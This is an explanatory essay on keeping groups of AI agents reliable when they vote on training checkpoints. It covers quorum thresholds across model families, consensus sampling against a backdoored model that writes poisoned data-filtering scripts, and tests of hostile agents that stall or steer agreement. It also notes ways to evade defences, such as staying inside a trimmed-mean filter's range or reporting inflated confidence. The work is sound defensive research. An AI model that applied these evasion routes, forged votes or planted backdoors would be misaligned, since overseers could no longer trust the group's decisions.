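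### Assuming that a whole family may fail

The organiser can avoid relying on test behaviour by assuming that all the copies in a family may err together. For the run of twenty, that means setting both e and u to 8. The three conditions then allow only one Byzantine agent among the others and require q to be exactly 11. This leaves no room for an honest agent outside A to miss a deadline while A is refusing good updates.

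Four families of five do much better with the same number of agents. With a threshold of 13, the group can withstand two Byzantine agents together with either of these failures:

- Two whole families approve a bad update. They and the Byzantine agents have at most 5 + 5 + 2 = 12 votes.
- One whole family refuses a good update. That leaves 20 − 5 − 2 = 13 votes, which is just enough.

If one of those families could also equivocate, the cautious rule would require 3 × (2 + 5) + 1 = 22 participants, compared with 31 for a family of eight.

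Adding a fourth family also has drawbacks. He and Yu point out that a more varied group can be slower and more expensive, and may have to share sensitive information with more companies. Some of the additional models may also be less capable, which increases u because they reject good proposals or fail to answer. And if three of the four families share a flaw, their 15 votes can pass a bad update at a threshold of 13.

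### Accepting only what several models could have written

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, describe a method that doesn't require models to recognise a bad proposal. It accepts an output only if several models had a reasonable chance of writing it. The user has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The method works as follows:

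1. Pick one of the k models at random and let it write an output, y.
2. Calculate the probability with which each of the k models would have written y.
3. Accept y with probability (average of the s smallest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities).
4. If y fails, start again. After R failed rounds, abstain, which means returning nothing.

For example, suppose one model from each of families A, B and C can write a script that filters training data. The model from A has a backdoor and writes a particular poisoned script half the time, while the other two would each write it once in a billion attempts. Picking a model at random would produce the poisoned script 17% of the time. With s = 2, the chance that a round returns it is the average of the two smallest probabilities, which is one in a billion.

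The chance of an unsafe output is guaranteed to be at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. This is because the chance of returning y in each round equals the average of the s smallest probabilities that the models assign to y. That average is at most the average over the s safest models, and R rounds can multiply it by at most R. The guarantee holds for any definition of "unsafe" and any behaviour by the other models, including collusion. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s models to get it through.

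The safety guarantee requires s safe models and access to every model's output probabilities. Getting an answer also requires the safe models to give substantial probability to some of the same outputs. Kalai and colleagues measure this overlap by adding up, over all outputs, the smallest probability that any safe model gives to each one. The total, Δ, is 1 for identical models and 0 for models with no outputs in common. If a majority of the models are safe, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most (1 − Δ/s)ᴿ. With two safe models out of three and Δ = 0.2, this bound is 0.9ᴿ, or 35% after ten rounds. Getting it below 1% takes 44 rounds, which also raises the limit on risk to 44 times that of the safe models.

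For firm yes-or-no votes, the method can return "approve" only if more than k − s voters approve. If the unsafe voters are the f Byzantine agents and the e mistaken ones, this is the validity condition, q > f + e. The method has no counterpart to the agreement condition because it assumes that a single party does the sampling honestly. Kalai and colleagues similarly describe their problem as more forgiving than Byzantine agreement because the models don't have to agree with one another. Without a trusted party, twenty agents would still have to agree on which output the method had returned, so the one-third bound would apply to that step on a slow network.

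In a small test, two of three image sources were ordinary and the third hid a credit card number in every picture. Over 30 prompts, the method never returned a picture with a hidden number. With one round it abstained on 37% of prompts, and with four rounds it never abstained. But both ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, especially in long texts. An organiser who chooses very different models to avoid shared flaws may therefore get more abstentions, just as a more varied group of voters can have a higher u.

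Later work has run into the same difficulty. To prevent subliminal learning, *Defense via Consensus* (2026) applies a related rule to training on text from several teacher models. With one of the models it tested, the method abstained in or just after an animal's name, where the two reference models shared no possible continuation.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) removes abstention by returning one of the rejected outputs if every round fails. The paper assumes that unsafe models are a minority and treats the chance of every round failing as negligible, but it isn't negligible when models overlap little. If each round has a 1% chance of accepting an output, the chance that twenty rounds all fail is 82%. There is little reason to accept this risk in training, because when the method abstains, the agents can keep the current checkpoint and try another proposal.

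## Whether language-model agents can run the agreement themselves

A voting threshold protects a training run only if something collects and counts the votes as the protocol prescribes. In one design, ordinary software does this on every participant's machine, and the language model supplies only a judgement, such as "approve" or "reject". In the other, the agents run the agreement themselves in conversation, exchanging proposals and reasons, revising their positions and deciding when the group has agreed.

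The guarantee behind the one-third bound covers only the design that uses software, because it assumes that all but the f faulty agents follow the protocol exactly. An agent told to "help the group agree" has no exact rule to follow, and an agent given one may still misapply it. Suppose each of twenty agents has a 1% chance of misapplying the rule in any round, and the discussion lasts fifty rounds. Each agent then has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of departing from the protocol at least once, so about eight will do so. All eight count as Byzantine under the theorem, although none is hostile, and a group of twenty can tolerate only six.

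### Software that counts the agents' votes

Agreement software prevents only accidental departures from the protocol by agents that are trying to comply. A misaligned agent that controls its machine can replace the program or sign a second vote with its key, so it still counts towards f. The software also spreads a bad decision as reliably as a good one.

Language-model agents can also change their answers after reading one another's reasoning. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes three agents that first answer a question with 17, 17 and 13. A vote at that point would adopt 17. After the agents exchange reasoning, their answers become 13, 17 and 13, and 13 is correct. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B changed 64 of 100 answers after such an exchange, while DeepSeek-R1 changed one. The paper's protocol, Aegean, waits until support for an answer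 is stable. But it assumes that agents fail only by stopping and that an agent shown a better answer can match it, so its guarantees don't cover agents that argue for a wrong answer.

A simpler remedy for a training run is to have the software accept only one signed vote from each agent on each numbered proposal. An agent that changes its mind has to wait for the next proposal. Quorums require honest agents to vote only once per question, and this rule ensures that they do.

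Some systems vote on one leader's answer at a time. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) points out that a hostile leader can then waste a round, and that a leader's poor answer can pass even when other agents have better ones. It proposes evaluating all the agents' answers at once.

### Agents that negotiate

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested the conversational design on a very simple task. Each honest agent starts with a random whole number between 0 and 50, and the group has to settle on one of those starting numbers. No honest agent has any reason to prefer one number to another. In each round, every agent sends all the others a number and a short justification, then votes to stop or continue. The game ends when two thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. It has three possible outcomes:

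- **Valid consensus.** The honest agents all hold the same number, and at least one of them started with it.
- **Invalid consensus.** The game stops, but the honest agents hold different numbers or a number that none of them started with.
- **No consensus.** The 50 rounds run out.

The first 600 runs had no hostile agents. Groups of 4, 8 or 16 used one of two open models, Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, and only 41.6% of runs ended in valid consensus. The larger model succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller one in 15.8%. Success fell from 46.6% in groups of 4 to 33.3% in groups of 16. A short program would have succeeded every time, for example by having every agent adopt the lowest number sent in the first round.

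Merely warning Qwen3-14B in its instructions that hostile agents might be present lowered the share of runs that reached valid consensus from 75.4% to 59.1%. It also doubled the time the model took to agree.

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four hostile agents to eight honest ones, all running Qwen3-14B, with 25 runs for each number of hostile agents. The success rate collapsed with even one hostile agent. The one-third bound allows up to three faults in a group of eleven, so most of these failures happened in groups that a suitable protocol could have protected. The theorem guarantees only that such a protocol exists, so other ways of reaching agreement can still fail.

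Nearly all the failures were time-outs, and invalid consensus was rare. The stopping rule helps explain this, because it requires two thirds of the group to vote to stop. With three or four hostile agents and eight honest ones, that means eight votes, so if the hostile agents never vote to stop, every honest agent has to. For a training run, a time-out is usually less harmful than invalid consensus because the agents keep their current checkpoint.

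But the result is weak evidence that hostile agents can't steer a group. The hostile agents were told to prevent agreement, not to promote a particular number, and no number was harmful. They also couldn't equivocate, because they had to send every agent the same message. Under that restriction, honest agents that ran a program could have agreed after one round by taking the median of the numbers they received, although the median might have been a hostile agent's number.

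*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) tested a mixture of the two designs. Fifteen honest agents, running the small model Llama 3.2 3B, played a similar game in which they only had to end with the same number. In some runs, a program deleted the f lowest and f highest numbers, as a trimmed mean does, before each agent saw the rest. The language model still chose the agent's next number.

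| Hostile agents added to fifteen honest ones | Agreement without the filter | Agreement with the filter set to f = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

Each figure comes from only ten runs, but the gap is large. More rounds did not help the unfiltered version. With six hostile agents, which is within the bound, it still failed in every run after thirty rounds.

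The filter also kept working when the number of hostile agents exceeded the bound. Anand and Pappas explain that the hostile agents pushed towards 0 or 50, where the filter deletes their numbers. A cleverer attacker could evade the filter by staying within the range of the honest agents' numbers.

### Stronger models and harder questions

The 41.6% success rate comes from small models and doesn't apply to current ones. In *AgentsNet*, Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025) asked groups of 4 to 16 agents to agree on 0 or 1. None of the agents were hostile, and each could message only its neighbours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded every time. Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded 85% of the time, but almost never in networks of 100 agents.

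*Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks* (Gao, 2026) tested six models from the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 series. In the harder of two tasks, six agents estimated how many workers a site needed. Each agent held different facts, and two of the facts described the same contract in different units. After ten rounds of sharing estimates and explanations, groups of Claude Sonnet 5.5 agents reached accurate estimates that agreed closely in all 40 runs, while groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents did so in only five. Across the six models, the group's median estimate was accurate in 68% of runs, but the members agreed closely in only 42%. Gao never asked the agents to agree, so these figures don't measure failed attempts at agreement, but they do show that a group's median can be accurate while its members disagree. When agents shared only numbers, 15% of runs ended in agreement on a wrong answer.

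*Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) likewise found that coordination depends strongly on the model, so an organiser can't assume one model's success rate holds for another.

Agents may be more likely to agree on a falsehood when a question touches on what the models already believe. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) measured how eight models with up to 9 billion parameters changed their confidence in a claim after reading another agent's view. The models sometimes moved away from the other agent's view or outside the range of opinions they had seen, although standard theories of gradual agreement assume that agents stay within that range. In simulations of 10,000 agents based on these measurements, the population became confident in false claims with four of the eight models, regardless of how the network connected the agents.

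*A Control-Theoretic Approach for Resource-Aware Consensus in Multi-Agent AI* (Flagg and Hernandez-Vargas, 2026) calculates how many rounds and tokens a group of agents needs to come close to agreement. The proof assumes that agents replace their beliefs with fixed weighted averages of one another's. Dhayalkar's measurements contradict this assumption for small models, which limits what the proof can guarantee about their conversations.

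### Weighting answers by confidence

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems*, report correct group decisions with six "Byzantine" agents among seven, far above one third. Their method has three steps:

1. Each answer receives a confidence score between 0 and 1. Either the agent states the score, or a small classifier estimates it from the model's internal values.
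2. An agent adopts a neighbour's answer if that answer has a higher score than its own.
3. The group chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence.

The "Byzantine" agents were simply weaker models. For each task, Zheng and colleagues chose ten questions that a stronger model usually answered correctly and a weaker one usually didn't. The table gives the percentage of agents that ended with the right answer.

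| Network of seven agents, six of them weak | Maths, stated confidence | Maths, classifier | Safety, stated confidence | Safety, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone connected | 90% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Star with the strong agent at the centre | 100% | 100% | 43% | 100% |
| Chain | 81% | 43% | 31% | 43% |
| Star with a weak agent at the centre | 69% | 29% | 4% | 29% |

The method relies on honest confidence scores. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* with a hostile agent that gave poor answers and always reported a confidence of 1. They compared it with their own method, in which each agent scores all the answers itself, discards up to F of those it scores below its own, and uses the rest to revise its answer. In these tests F was 3, and the agents repeated the process for six rounds.

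Most groups had four strong agents, two weak ones and one hostile one. Lee and colleagues count the weak agents as Byzantine too, so three of the seven agents are faulty, one more than the bound allows. The next table shows how often the majority of the non-hostile agents was right. Each cell gives figures for a fully connected network, a sparser network designed for robustness, and a random network, in that order.

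| Task | Weak and hostile agents | Weighted by reported confidence | Scored by the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 problems from MATH | 2 weak, 1 hostile | 49 / 38 / 42% | 78 / 79 / 78% |
| 30 common-sense questions | 2 weak, 1 hostile | 17 / 27 / 23% | 83 / 80 / 77% |
| AIME 2025, a maths competition | 2 weak, 1 hostile | 0 / 0 / 0% | 77 / 83 / 80% |
| HMMT-25, a maths competition | 3 hostile | 10 / 10% / not tested | 93 / 93% / not tested |

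The HMMT-25 test used GPT-5.6 Sol for the four honest agents, and each answered every problem correctly before the discussion. Receiver scoring, the better method, limited the damage from hostile agents, but consulting the others still reduced the honest agents' accuracy.

### Why success above one third does not refute the bound

Problems with checkable answers don't require agreement in the theorem's sense. Agents that can each solve a maths problem will give the same answer without exchanging messages. But they can't calculate which of two valid checkpoints the group has adopted, because that depends on what the other agents decide.

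The faulty agents in these tests also behaved in a few fixed ways. Under the bound, if a third or more of the participants may be faulty, every protocol fails against at least one possible behaviour. Lee and colleagues' hostile agent replayed a weaker model's answers. Zheng and colleagues' weak agents followed the method as instructed, so they weren't Byzantine under the theorem's definition. In the earlier voting conditions, they count towards e, the number of compliant agents that make the same mistake.

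Accuracy is also a different goal from agreement. In Zheng and colleagues' star network with a weak agent at the centre, the classifier version chose the right group answer every time, although five of the seven agents ended with a wrong answer. If six of seven agents really are Byzantine, only one honest agent remains, so agreement among honest agents is trivial.

### When copies are confidently wrong together

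Confidence weighting is especially risky with copies of one model. Suppose the twenty agents vote on a dataset with a hidden flaw. Family A's eight agents all miss the flaw and approve the dataset with 0.95 confidence. The twelve agents in families B and C notice something wrong and reject the dataset with 0.80 confidence.

The dataset gets eight votes, so it fails under an ordinary quorum of fourteen. It passes under Zheng and colleagues' rule because the agents that approve it have higher average confidence than those that reject it. Any agent in B or C connected to one in A will also switch to approval in the second step, so the final vote may be unanimous.

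Adding up the confidence scores instead of averaging them helps here, because rejection wins by 12 × 0.80 = 9.6 to 8 × 0.95 = 7.6. But if B and C are only 0.60 confident, their total falls to 7.2 and the flawed dataset passes, even though no agent has lied. Estimating confidence with a classifier may not help, since a classifier that misreads one copy will probably misread all eight.

Receiver scoring protects B and C from A's inflated confidence if they can recognise the flaw. But A's agents may score one another's answers highly and discard correct answers from the other families. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent can remain stuck in an error this way.

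### Certifying what agents write

A certificate of agreement is a set of signatures from 2f + 1 participants on the same data. This format suits votes but not explanations, because two agents that agree rarely explain their reasons in the same words. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol that can certify a verdict together with a numerical summary of the reasons for it.

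They proved that, for equally strong guarantees, certifying the reasons can't let more decisions through than certifying the majority verdict alone. In their tests, both methods approved the same tasks. An auditor who no longer has the original text can still use the summary to check, though imperfectly, whether a later account matches the reasons.

Filtering explanations by meaning worked poorly. Xu and colleagues created attacks that kept the verdict but corrupted the reasoning. At a setting that wrongly rejected 5% of honest explanations, a model that compares meanings caught at most 8% of the attacks, while a simpler comparison of wording caught 38% to 80%. Honest explanations varied so much that the corrupted ones didn't stand out. A stricter output format made the honest explanations about twenty times more alike.

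Xu and colleagues also found that their own protocol could certify a verdict held by only a minority of the honest agents. Five honest agents judged the evidence for a claim insufficient, and three judged that it supported the claim. Two hostile agents joined the three, and the published rule broke the five-to-five tie in favour of "support". Five supporters met the requirement of 2f + 1 for f = 2, so the protocol certified that verdict. Xu and colleagues fixed the problem by requiring a lead of at least one vote. The earlier agreement condition, 2q − n > f, would also have prevented it, because it requires seven supporters in a group of ten.

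### Choosing between the designs

An organiser should therefore let software run the agreement and let agents judge the proposals. For the run of twenty agents, the software would send each agent the hash of a proposed checkpoint, accept one signed "approve" or "reject" in a fixed format, and check whether at least fourteen approved. Agents can help to write that software. *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026) describes a system that helps coding agents design agreement protocols and formally verify them, under the direction of a human expert. A formal proof covers every possible execution of the modelled protocol, whereas agents that try to agree through conversation could fail in any run.

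Discussion can help agents notice a flaw, but it can also spread a confident mistake. If the organiser allows discussion, the software should first record each agent's independent judgement, so the organiser can see whether the discussion changed the result. The tests used to estimate e and u should include the same discussion.

Larger and newer models might make conversation much more reliable, but these experiments don't settle that. The Qwen3 and Llama tests used small models, Gao's had no hostile agents, and the test with GPT-5.6 Sol measured accuracy on maths problems. None tested a current frontier model alongside hostile agents that equivocate, adapt to the defence and pursue a particular outcome, or on a network that delays messages unpredictably. Even a group that reached agreement 99% of the time would fail to agree about ten times in a training run with 1,000 checkpoint votes.
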